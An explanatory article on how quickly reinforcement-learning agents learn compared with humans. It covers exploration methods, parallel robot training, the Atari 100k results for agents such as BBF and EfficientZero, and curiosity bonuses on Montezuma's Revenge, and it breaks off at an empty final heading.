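# How fast learning robots and agents find solutions, compared with humans

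## How a learning agent searches, and how its speed is measured

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions from the results of its own actions. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well, without being shown the right answer. Researchers have used these methods to train programs that play video games, walk on four legs and turn objects over in a robot hand. The usual complaint is that such programs need an enormous amount of practice, often millions of actions, to learn things that a person picks up in minutes. How fair this complaint is depends on how the programs search, how one measures speed, and what each learner could already do at the start.

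### The learning loop

Researchers call the learning program an agent, whether or not it has a robot body. For example, an agent might control a wheeled robot that has to find a charging dock on a tiled floor with walls. At each turn, the agent observes which tile the robot is on and picks one of four actions: north, south, east or west. The robot moves one tile in that direction, or stays where it is if a wall blocks it. The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number, in this case 1 if the robot has reached the dock and 0 otherwise. One action and its observed result make up one environment step, the usual unit of experience. The battery lasts 20 moves, after which someone carries the robot back to the start and a new attempt, called an episode, begins. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes, and learning means changing that rule so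 that later attempts collect more reward.

Because actions often pay off late, "more reward" needs a definition. The quantity to be made large is the return: the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so shorter routes come out slightly ahead. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the robot's agent would have no ground for preferring any move except the very last one. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks. For a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon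 of about two seconds.

One large group of methods learns values: the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. Q-learning, the standard example, moves that estimate after every step part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. Every estimate is zero until the robot first reaches the dock, so until then the estimates give it no guidance. The first arrival raises only the estimate for the final move. The next time the robot steps onto the tile where it made that move, the estimate for that step rises too. Over repeated visits the increases spread back to the start, and the agent can then reach the dock by taking the action with the highest estimate in each situation. Camera images or a walking body present too many situations to store in a table,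 so a neural network supplies the estimates instead.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, that give each action a probability. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm shifts the parameters a little so that the actions from high-return attempts become more probable. This suits robots because it works equally well for continuous actions, such as joint angles, and for a choice among four moves. However, the estimates of how to shift the parameters are noisy, and learning can be slow. Murphy adds that for many kinds of policy the method provably converges, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists. If a second dock worth 0.1 stood three tiles from the start, a policy that always drove there could be a local optimum, since any small change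 would delay the 0.1 or lose it.

### How many behaviours there are to search

If the good dock is exactly 20 moves away, with a single shortest route, only one sequence of moves reaches it before the battery runs out. With 4 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 sequences, so an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it arrives only after a long run of correct actions, and until then every attempt looks equally bad.

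A real robot making one move a second would need about 700,000 years to make the 22 trillion moves. Simulation reduces the time but doesn't change the odds of success. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a system for training agents on small browser games and measured about 1.07 million agent steps a second on one machine with four graphics processors (GPUs). At that rate, the same moves would take roughly eight months.

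Adding a reward halfway along the route shortens the search far more than faster hardware does. If the tenth tile gives a reward when the robot stands there after ten moves, random play finds it once in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. Once the agent has learned to repeat those ten moves, it can search for the remaining ten from there, which takes about another million attempts. The two searches take about two million attempts in total instead of a trillion, which cuts the time on the same machine from eight months to about 40 seconds. This assumes that the agent can repeat the first half reliably while it varies the second, and that whoever placed the extra reward knew that the tenth tile was on the route. A badly placed reward can teach the wrong behaviour altogether.

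Theorists use a simpler version of this puzzle. In the "deep-sea" problem of *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), the agent chooses between two moves at each of N steps and reaches a chest only if it chooses correctly every time. An agent that moves at random needs 2ᴺ episodes on average, or about 1.1 quadrillion for N = 50 (the paper gives "over a quintillion", about a thousand times too many). The robot's floor is equivalent to N = 40, since 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰. The paper also describes an algorithm that solves the problem within N episodes, because it learns the right move from at least one more cell in each episode.

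The gap between 2ᴺ and N comes from counting different things. There are a trillion sequences of moves across the robot's floor, but if the floor has 100 tiles there are only 400 combinations of tile and move. An agent that used every attempt to test at least one untried combination would have the whole floor mapped within 400 attempts. Exhaustive search is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task must be. It is a better guide to what happens when an agent has no plan for gathering information, and the most common way of exploring comes close to that. (Floors with 100 distinct tiles are also a kindness to the agent. A legged robot never stands in exactly the same situation twice, so it has to generalise from similar ones.)

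### Ways of exploring

Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, each of the three lower-valued actions has a 2.5% chance of being chosen at every step, so none is ever ruled out permanently. Choosing actions this way takes very little computation.

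Epsilon-greedy's weakness is that it chooses each random action independently. The robot strays one tile off its habitual route and heads back at the next step, a pattern called dithering. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proves that, for one class of value-learning algorithm, epsilon-greedy needs exponentially many episodes on a long chain of states. So does Boltzmann exploration, a smoother variant that sets each action's probability by its estimated value. A learned habit can even make the agent less likely to succeed than if it acted purely at random. Suppose the agent has found the feeble dock, and its estimates now favour turning back at every tile of the route to the good one. Each correct move then has a 2.5% chance, and ten in a row come about once in 10 quadrillion attempts, against once in a million for an agent that has learned nothing. Murphy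 describes a simple fix in which the robot repeats each random action for several steps, so that it travels some distance before the habit takes over again.

Policy-gradient learners face a similar obstacle. If no attempt in a batch reaches the goal, there is nothing to reinforce, and the estimated gradient is zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that on such a chain even the exact gradient, which no real agent has, can be exponentially small in the length of the task. The learner then barely changes, which looks much like convergence.

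An exploration bonus is an extra reward that is larger the less often the agent has tried an action in a given situation. A robot looking for its dock therefore earns reward for visiting new tiles long before it reaches the dock. *MADE* (2021) applies a related idea to policy gradients, adding a term that favours moving away from regions the agent has already explored. On a chain of states that gives a reward only if the agent picks one particular action every time, this version quickly found the best policy, while the plain gradient method needs exponentially many iterations.

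In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic (a policy-gradient method that also learns values) could not get past a depth of about 14 on the deep-sea problem within 100,000 episodes. A method that seeks out actions of uncertain value reached the goal at depth 250 in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes each, and the number of episodes it needed grew with the square of the depth instead of exponentially. These are toy problems built to expose this one weakness, so the margins are weak evidence about ordinary tasks. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which has rare rewards but visually complex screens, is a harder test.

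An agent can also plan with a world model, which is a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. Methods that use one are model-based, and methods that learn values or a policy without one are model-free. Once a robot has bumped into enough walls, its agent can compute the shortest way to an untested corner instead of finding it by moving around. Murphy's reason for using a model is that model-free methods can need very many interactions with the world, which matters when each interaction is expensive. In practice, the agent alternates between learning the model and planning with it, and the unfinished model helps to decide which experience to collect next. A plan can be only as good as the model's predictions, and small errors build up over a long plan.

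### What "fast" can mean

If 4,096 simulated robots each practise for one hour, together they gather 4,096 hours of experience, which would take a single robot about 171 days (4,096 ÷ 24). The person running the simulation might wait only an hour. Both figures are correct answers to "how long did it take to learn?", and other measures give further correct answers.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, in simulation to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. They then ran the trained policy on the physical robot, a step called simulation-to-reality transfer. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second.

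| Measure | The walking run of Rudin and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Environment steps | 4,096 robots × 24 steps × 1,500 policy updates, about 147 million |
| Simulated time | about 34 days in total, 12 minutes for each robot |
| Wall-clock time | under 20 minutes |
| Computation | one workstation with a single GPU, for those minutes |
| Human help | no figure in hours; it included writing nine reward terms and tuning their weights |

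The first two rows concern sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level. Wall-clock time, the time that passes in the world, is a separate measure. Rudin and colleagues list earlier walking controllers that took between 12 and 120 hours to train, so their own result greatly reduced the wait. It did so by running simulated robots in parallel. Each robot covered its twelve simulated minutes at roughly the pace of a real machine, but training still used 34 days of walking in total, so sample efficiency remained low.

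Experience from many robots is also not fully interchangeable with experience from one. When the team kept the amount of data per update constant but spread it over more robots, performance eventually dropped sharply because each robot contributed too short a stretch of movement. The algorithm performed poorly with fewer than about 25 consecutive steps, or half a second, per robot. Performance also fell, though less sharply, with too few robots, because successive steps from one robot are similar and the same amount of data was therefore less varied.

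More recent work has shortened training further. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained full-body walking policies for two humanoid robots on a single GPU, running thousands of simulations in parallel with random pushes and rough ground. Their algorithms store past experience and train on it repeatedly, whereas the algorithms usually used for such robots discard each batch after use. The team found that more learning updates per simulation step usually shortened training, because the extra computation reduced the number of steps needed. The 15-minute figure applies only to the walking task. To train robots to imitate whole-body human movements such as a dance, the same team used four GPUs and up to 16,384 parallel simulations.

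Papers report hours of human help less often than any other measure. Seo and colleagues describe the normal working cycle: engineers train a policy, put it on the robot, find an error in the simulator, correct it and train again from the start. The fifteen minutes cover only the training step, not the engineers' work on the robot and the simulator. The team working on the four-legged robot also had to retune the rewards, because early policies often dragged a leg or held the body oddly high or low.

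The human hours that training requires are hard to overlook on physical hardware. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), learning a stable two-legged gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a real robot, with a person there throughout to reset it and watch for danger. That estimate looks high if one counts only motion, since 50 million steps at 50 actions a second take under twelve days. A slower control rate, or time lost to falls, resets and repairs, would have to account for the difference.

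### Finishing lines and prior knowledge

Measuring learning speed also requires choosing an endpoint, and the literature uses at least three. An agent can be timed until it first succeeds, until it matches a person, or until it reaches the best performance it will ever reach. The robot that finds the dock by luck has succeeded once, but it may need many more visits before it can go there at will. In the ANYmal training, the simulated robots could cross slopes and go down stairs after 500 policy updates. After 1,000 they had reached the hardest level of every terrain, and the team continued to 1,500 to let performance settle. The same kind of run therefore took about 49, 98 or 147 million steps, depending on the endpoint.

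Matching human performance is the hardest of these thresholds to pin down. Truong and colleagues asked 20 people to play eight small games for 100 seconds each, then trained agents on the same games with two standard algorithms. At least one algorithm reached the human average on six of the eight games. Reaching it took a million steps on a version of Flappy Bird and 81 million on CoinRun, a platform game. Assuming the games ran at 60 frames a second for the human players, each person had about 6,000 steps of play per game, so the agents needed roughly 170 times as much experience on Flappy Bird and 13,500 times as much on CoinRun. The gap is much smaller when measured in time. At about 350,000 steps a second, the training speed the team measured for the network used on CoinRun, 81 million steps take just under four minutes, compared with the players' 100 seconds.

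Both ratios depend on how the comparison was made. The human average came from people who had just started playing each game, so it is easier to reach than an average from practised players would be. No agent reached the human average on the remaining two games, and any average over the six successes leaves out those failures.

The players also had prior knowledge that the agents lacked, meaning whatever a learner brings to a task from evolution, earlier life or earlier training. The players were between 19 and 54 years old. The researchers told them only about the controls, but adults already know that things fall and that gaps are for passing through, and they very likely know how other video games work. The agents had to learn from images 64 pixels wide and high, without being told which patches of colour were objects. So the agents' 81 million steps included learning to see as well as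 learning to play, while the players' 100 seconds went only on learning the game. The robot's floor is a smaller example. Someone who looks down on it from above can trace the route on the first attempt, but they would lose much of that advantage if they had only a tile number on a screen and four unmarked keys.

Agents that start "from nothing" also use knowledge from their designers. ANYmal's policy received 108 measurements of the ground around the robot and a motor controller that turned target joint positions into torques. It trained on a curriculum in which stair height rose from 5 to 20 centimetres as the robots improved. When Rudin and colleagues applied the method to Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk. Seo and colleagues penalised their humanoid policies for crossing the feet. An agent gets much more knowledge from a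 demonstration to copy or from pretraining (training on other data before the task at hand).

Whether to count this earlier experience depends on the question. A factory manager who wants a robot to learn a new job by next week cares only about the additional attempts, regardless of whether the head start came from simulation, human recordings or an engineer's reward function. Someone comparing how much brains and algorithms learn from each experience has to count the earlier training too, and then decide how to count a human's childhood and evolutionary history.

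## Atari games: from weeks of play to two hours

The Atari 2600 was a home video-game console launched in 1977. Its games became a standard test for reinforcement learning because one piece of software, the Arcade Learning Environment, can run dozens of them. The software gives the agent the screen image and uses changes in the score as the reward, so the same learning program can try a maze, a boxing match and a shooting game without anyone rewriting it.

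In February 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described a program called DQN (deep Q-network) in the journal *Nature*. It learned 49 Atari games using the same network design and settings. It started afresh on each game and played 200 million frames, which is more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The professional games tester who provided the human scores had about two hours of practice per game, so DQN had over 450 times as much. DQN achieved more than 75% of the human score in 29 of the 49 games, according to the technology news site TechCentral.ie.

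### How DQN learned

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of the table of estimates. The network receives recent screen images and outputs an estimate for each joystick action. The agent explores by the epsilon-greedy rule. Plain Q-learning with a network does very badly on these games, and two additions account for most of DQN's improvement.

One part of DQN is its replay memory, which stores the screen, action, reward and next screen from each step. After every four steps of play, DQN draws a random batch from this memory and adjusts the network to move its estimates closer to their targets. Successive frames look almost the same, so a network that trains on them in order adapts to the current screen and loses what it learned earlier. Random batches mix old and new situations, and the agent can learn from the same step more than once.

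The other addition is the target network, a second copy of the network that DQN uses to compute all the targets. The target for an estimate is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If the second term came from the network being trained, each adjustment would also move the target, and errors could build on one another. The copy stays fixed while the main network trains, and at intervals the program updates it with the newly learned weights.

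Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce a test of the two additions. On Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, the agent scored 3 points with neither addition, 10 with one alone, 241 with the other alone, and 317 with both. The 10 almost certainly belongs to the version without replay, since Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that disabling replay made performance severely worse.

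DQN's best-known discovery also came in Breakout. A skilled player digs a tunnel through the wall and sends the ball behind it, where it bounces around and destroys many bricks without further effort. DQN found this strategy after 600 sessions of play, according to TechCentral.ie. The delay makes sense because a brick gives points as soon as the ball hits it, wherever it is, so the bricks of a future tunnel seem no better than the rest until a tunnel opens. An agent that keeps missing the ball will rarely open one. Once it has seen the payoff a few times, its higher value estimates can spread back to the shots that led there.

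### Scoring an agent against a person

Points in one game aren't comparable with points in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1. Later papers put random play on Breakout at 1.7 points and the human at 30.5, so an agent with 317 points gets (317 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 10.9, meaning its gain over random play is nearly eleven times the human's. Google Research multiplies the score by 100 to give a percentage.

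Scores that high can make the mean over many games misleading. An agent that scored 10.9 on Breakout and 0 on nine other games would have a mean of 1.09, which looks slightly better than human, but a median of 0. The score has no upper limit in games where points keep accumulating, while an agent that has learned nothing usually scores about 0, so a few very high scores can hide many failures. The median shows how the agent does on a typical game, but it ignores how badly the agent does on its worst ones.

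### The two-hour test

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent roughly the same practice as the human tester. The agent may take 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, for a total of 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes at 60 frames a second. Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark along with their agent, SimPLe, which learns to predict how a game will continue and practises on its predictions.

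Scores rose quickly over the next few years. The means and medians below come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and the last column counts the games in which each agent beat the human score in the paper's table.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 of 26 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 | 14 of 26 |
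| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |

The last row doesn't match the 26 individual scores that Wang and colleagues list for EfficientZero V2. Those scores give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so some figure in the table must be wrong. With either set of figures, EfficientZero V2 is ahead of the other three on both measures.

Four games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull) supply 57% of the total behind BBF's mean score. Its mean on the other 22 is 1.14, and it lost to the human in 14 of the 26. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) nevertheless call BBF superhuman in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, because they use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. BBF gets 1.045 on this measure and EfficientZero 1.020. The interquartile mean is a reasonable way to keep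 a few huge scores from dominating, but it also leaves out the games in which the agent did worst.

### Where the gains came from

EfficientZero uses a world model. One network turns the screen into a compact internal state, and another predicts the next state and reward after each action. A third network proposes promising actions, and a fourth estimates the value of a state. Before each move, the agent runs a tree search with these networks. It tries several actions in the model, looks further ahead along the more promising sequences, and plays the action with the best predicted result.

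The search also produces training data. The policy network learns to suggest right away the moves that the search found by looking ahead, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Each real step supports many imagined ones. This works only if the model is accurate, and score changes alone provide little data for training it, so EfficientZero also trains the model to make its predicted next state match the state computed from the actual next screen.

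EfficientZero V2 changes how the agent learns from old experience by estimating the value of a past situation with a forward search that uses the current policy and model. The stored rewards reflect the policy in use at the time, which may have been much worse than the current one, so relying on them could make the agent underrate situations it now knows how to exploit. The agent still uses the stored rewards early in training, when the model is poor, and for recent experience.

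BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", reaches a similar level without planning. It relies mainly on training repeatedly on stored steps. DQN updates its network once every four steps, which would make 25,000 updates in the two-hour test. BBF makes eight updates per step, or 800,000. EfficientZero makes 1.2 updates per step, but each uses a batch eight times the size of BBF's, so Schwarzer and colleagues consider the amount of training comparable.

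A network trained this hard on so little experience fits its early experience too closely and then learns poorly from what comes later. To counter this, BBF resets the final layers to random values every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play, and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random ones. The network then relearns from the stored experience, which by now includes better play. Removing the resets clearly lowered BBF's scores.

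After each reset, BBF also changes how far ahead it looks. At first it adds up ten actual rewards before relying on an estimate, which speeds up learning but makes the final values less accurate. Over the next 10,000 updates, it reduces the number of rewards from ten to three and raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997. The higher discount factor extends the agent's horizon from about 2 seconds of play to about 22.

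BBF's network is much larger than DQN's, but when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor without other changes, its performance collapsed. BBF also trains its network to predict its own future internal states, much as EfficientZero does, and scored substantially worse without this task. DQN's target network had been dropped from some other recent agents as unnecessary, but it was critical with BBF's larger network.

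### How far "human-level" holds

The human level in these papers is the score of a professional tester after about two hours of practice per game. This is a weak baseline, only 30.5 points on Breakout, and it makes the agents look better. *GDI* (2021) uses a harder standard, human world records. It puts the time a person needs to set an Atari world record at a few months or years, compared with tens of years of play for Agent57, an agent that beat the usual human scores on every game in the standard set. But counting only two hours of practice makes the human look like a faster learner, because it leaves out the tester's career of playing other games.

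Researchers may also have tuned their agents to the 26 test games. BBF's designers ran many experiments on those games to choose its components, and none of that play counts towards the 111 minutes. To check for this, Schwarzer and colleagues tried BBF on 29 other Atari games. They also made the software repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Both BBF and DQN did worse on the new games than on the original 26. On both sets, BBF after two hours roughly matched DQN after 500 times as much play, so tuning doesn't explain the improvement over DQN. The test doesn't settle whether tuning helped BBF match humans, because that claim rests on the 26 games alone.

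The agents fail badly on some of those 26 games. On Private Eye, the human scored 69,571 points, EfficientZero V2 about 100 and BBF 40, while random play gets 25. On Seaquest, EfficientZero V2 scored 1,974 against the human's 42,055. On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, EfficientZero V2 scored 0, the same as random play, even though BBF scored 25.5, close to the human's 29.6. The player earns a point only when the chicken reaches the far side, so rewards are sparse. Montezuma's Revenge, the best-known game with sparse rewards, isn't among the 26.

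The two hours also exclude computing time. EfficientZero took about 8.5 hours with four GPUs and 512 processor cores. BBF needs about ten hours on half of an A100, a data-centre GPU, to learn from its 111 minutes of play. BBF therefore computes for 0.36 seconds per step, although each step lasts only 0.067 seconds in the game. This is possible because the game pauses between steps, whereas on real hardware the surroundings keep moving while the agent computes.

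### A robot at the joystick

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) removed that pause in *Physical Atari*. Their robot pushes an ordinary Atari joystick with small motors and watches the game through a camera. The game runs on a separate device, which also displays the reward on its screen as a machine-readable pattern. About 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames of the game, pass between a new image appearing on the screen and the joystick reaching the right position. This delay is similar to a human reaction time, but it doesn't include the time a neural network needs to choose the action.

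The agent made 30 decisions a second, so it had 33 milliseconds for each one, about a tenth of the time BBF uses. To reduce the delay, it sent each action first, then learned before the next image arrived. The algorithm resembled DQN, with a replay memory and a target network, but it drew part of every training batch from the most recent steps.

The team trained it on six games, four or five times each. The runs took about 145 hours in total, with no human intervention. Each lasted roughly five to six hours, or more than half a million decisions. The agents did learn, but Javed and colleagues measured the average reward per step over the whole run, including early mistakes, so their results can't be compared with the human-normalised scores above.

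Getting the machine to run unattended took a lot of engineering. Plastic gears wore out, screws came loose, and the robot's jerky movements wore out a joystick that people can use for years. The team changed the parts, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that cuts the force when a motor draws too much current. They also tested how well policies learned on one robot worked on another, and found that policies could perform significantly worse when conditions differed even slightly from those they were learned in.

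### Easier games that agents fail

Simulated agents can be just as sensitive to small changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained Atari agents on modified versions of their games, usually easier ones. The games' source code isn't public, so they altered values in the console's memory while the games ran. In the modified Freeway, the cars stand still, and in Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone. In Space Invaders, the shields are shifted sideways by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice.

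Every type of agent did much worse overall on the modified games. The reason is clearest in Pong, a simple version of table tennis. The computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is from the paddle. Earlier work had found that agents rely on this cue. When the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the cue disappears and the agents play badly, although the ball is still visible.

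For the human comparison, about 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. People did better on the variation in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels handled changes of colour well but still failed on most rule changes.

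This is good evidence that a high score doesn't show that an agent has learned the game the way a person has. But the comparison is less even than the paper's title suggests. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did worse on them, so we can't tell from the results how common such failures are across the more than 224 variations the team built. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version, whereas the agents could not update their networks. The paper also defines "intelligence" narrowly in a footnote, as the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task.

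The study also did not test the two-hour agents. Most of the agents it tested had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, as DQN did. EfficientZero and BBF see far less of a game, so they may have had less chance to learn its peculiarities, or they may depend on them just as much. The study does undermine the use of a human-normalised score as a measure of understanding. IMPALA's scores fell on the modified games but still averaged above the human level.

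### New games and untrained players

The PlayTrain study is an outside check on Atari 100k. In it, 20 people played eight small games for 100 seconds each. A language model wrote the games, some of which are clones of Atari titles such as Breakout and Seaquest. The agents played each episode with a new random seed, which makes it harder to do well by memorising one layout. Truong and colleagues used one configuration for all games, with no per-game tuning.

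Under these conditions, the agents needed more than the two-hour limit on both games for which the team gives a step count. If each step is one frame, as in the team's speed measurements, the million steps on the Flappy Bird clone are two and a half times the 400,000 frames that Atari 100k allows, and the 81 million steps on CoinRun are about 200 times that allowance, or over 15 days of play at 60 frames a second. PPO, a policy-gradient method, reached the human average on the Flappy Bird clone but not on CoinRun, and IMPALA did the reverse. Neither reached it on Caveflyer or VVVVVV, a platform game in which the player flips gravity.

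PPO and IMPALA date from 2017 and 2018, and neither plans with a world model or reuses stored experience as heavily as BBF. The 81 million steps therefore better reflect how a standard algorithm performs on a new game without adjustment, and are a poor basis for estimating what the most sample-efficient agents would need on the same game. Even on the Flappy Bird clone, the agent needed about 4.6 hours of play to match what untrained adults did in 100 seconds.

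## Montezuma's Revenge: searching when reward is rare

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player guides an explorer through a labyrinth of rooms full of traps, collecting keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms. Researchers use the game to test exploration because a player can make many correct moves in a row without scoring a point.

### The first key

To earn the first reward, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over a rolling skull and climb another ladder to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists these moves to show why random play does so badly. Walking off a platform or touching the skull kills the explorer. Reaching the key earns 100 points, and using it to open either of two doors back near the start earns another 300.

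An agent chooses among 18 joystick actions every four frames. Its chance of completing the route is the product of its chances of completing each stage, as it was on the tiled floor. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that an agent acting at random gets about one reward every half a million steps, or nine hours of play.

DQN's 200 million frames contain 50 million steps. Purely random play would reach the key about a hundred times in that many steps, yet DQN scored 0. One likely reason is that the agent's learned behavior may lead away from the key, and epsilon-greedy exploration rarely overrides that behavior for long. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a policy-gradient method called A3C learned to get the explorer killed almost immediately and also scored 0 after more than 200 million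 frames. Another likely reason is that when DQN reaches the key, that step is one among hundreds of thousands in its replay memory, so the random training batches seldom include it.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that some standard algorithms reach about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. So DQN scored zero partly because it failed to learn from rare successes. But more practice alone didn't take the standard algorithms much further. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that none had passed 2,500 points or finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames.

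### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

Once someone who knew the first room added rewards for reaching chosen spots along the way, the A3C agent got out consistently and averaged 400 points. A novelty bonus is meant to have the same effect without a person marking the route.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added this bonus to the game's own reward:

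bonus(x) = 0.05 / √(N̂(x) + 0.01)

Here N̂(x) is an estimate of how many times the agent has seen screen x. The agent earns 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for a screen it has seen once, and 0.005 for one it has seen a hundred times.

The difficulty is in the counting. The agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice, so true counts would be nearly all zero. Bellemare and colleagues instead trained a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Call this probability ρ before the model learns from screen x, and ρ′ after it has learned from x once more. If the two behaved like ordinary frequencies, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where n̂ is the estimated total number of screens. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

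N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 1%. If seeing the screen once more raises that probability to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to 1.10%, the pseudo-count is about 10, because a model that has seen many similar screens changes little after another one. Seeing one screen also raises the pseudo-counts of screens that look like it, whereas a literal count treats each screen separately.

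A DQN-style agent with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 rooms. By 100 million frames, half as many as DQN was trained on, one run was regularly scoring 6,600. That run was unusually good, since Burda and colleagues give the method's mean as 3,700. The bonus doesn't account for all of this progress, because Bellemare and colleagues also mixed the rewards the agent went on to collect into its learning targets, which improved results with and without the bonus.

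### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, measures novelty with two neural networks instead of a density model. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent sees. Its error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

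The team also had the agent count future novelty bonuses beyond the end of the current game. An agent that counts only the novelty left in the current game has a strong reason to avoid risky jumps, because dying would end its bonuses. A curious human player loses less by dying, since they can start again and return to the same spot. The game's own points still stopped counting at game over. Otherwise, as Burda and colleagues note, the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

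RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the human benchmark and 2,497 for the same algorithm without the novelty bonus. It used 1.97 billion frames, or 380 days of continuous play. Agents rewarded only for novelty, not for points, still found more than half the rooms, since exploring further required collecting keys to open doors. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level.

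The final obstacle takes planning because the first level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room is behind two doors. The agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, which means giving up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so the agent saved them only by accident. They conclude that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

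### How a curiosity bonus misleads

An agent can maximise the bonus without making progress in the game. In the standard thought experiment, the noisy television, the bonus is the agent's error in predicting the next image. Random static is never predictable, so an agent that finds a screen showing it can earn the bonus forever by watching.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. They changed RND to predict features of the next screen and kept everything else the same. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore can't predict whether one more step will take it into the next room, so its error there never disappears. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, and its mean score was 400. RND avoids this problem because the current screen fully determines its target.

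RND agents had an odd habit that the paper calls "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates or getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, so the bonus for them stays high. Letting the bonus continue after game over may also contribute, since the agent then loses little by dying.

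Rewarding an agent for novelty can teach it to avoid its goal. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) placed an agent in a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Picking up the coin gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. With a large novelty bonus, the best behaviour was to avoid the coin and visit every other square.

People are drawn to randomness as well. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, participants searched for a goal in an environment with traps and a region of random outcomes. As the first search went on, they spent less time in the traps but more in the random region. The attraction had limits, since in later rounds they searched less the more their goal was worth.

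### Returning before exploring

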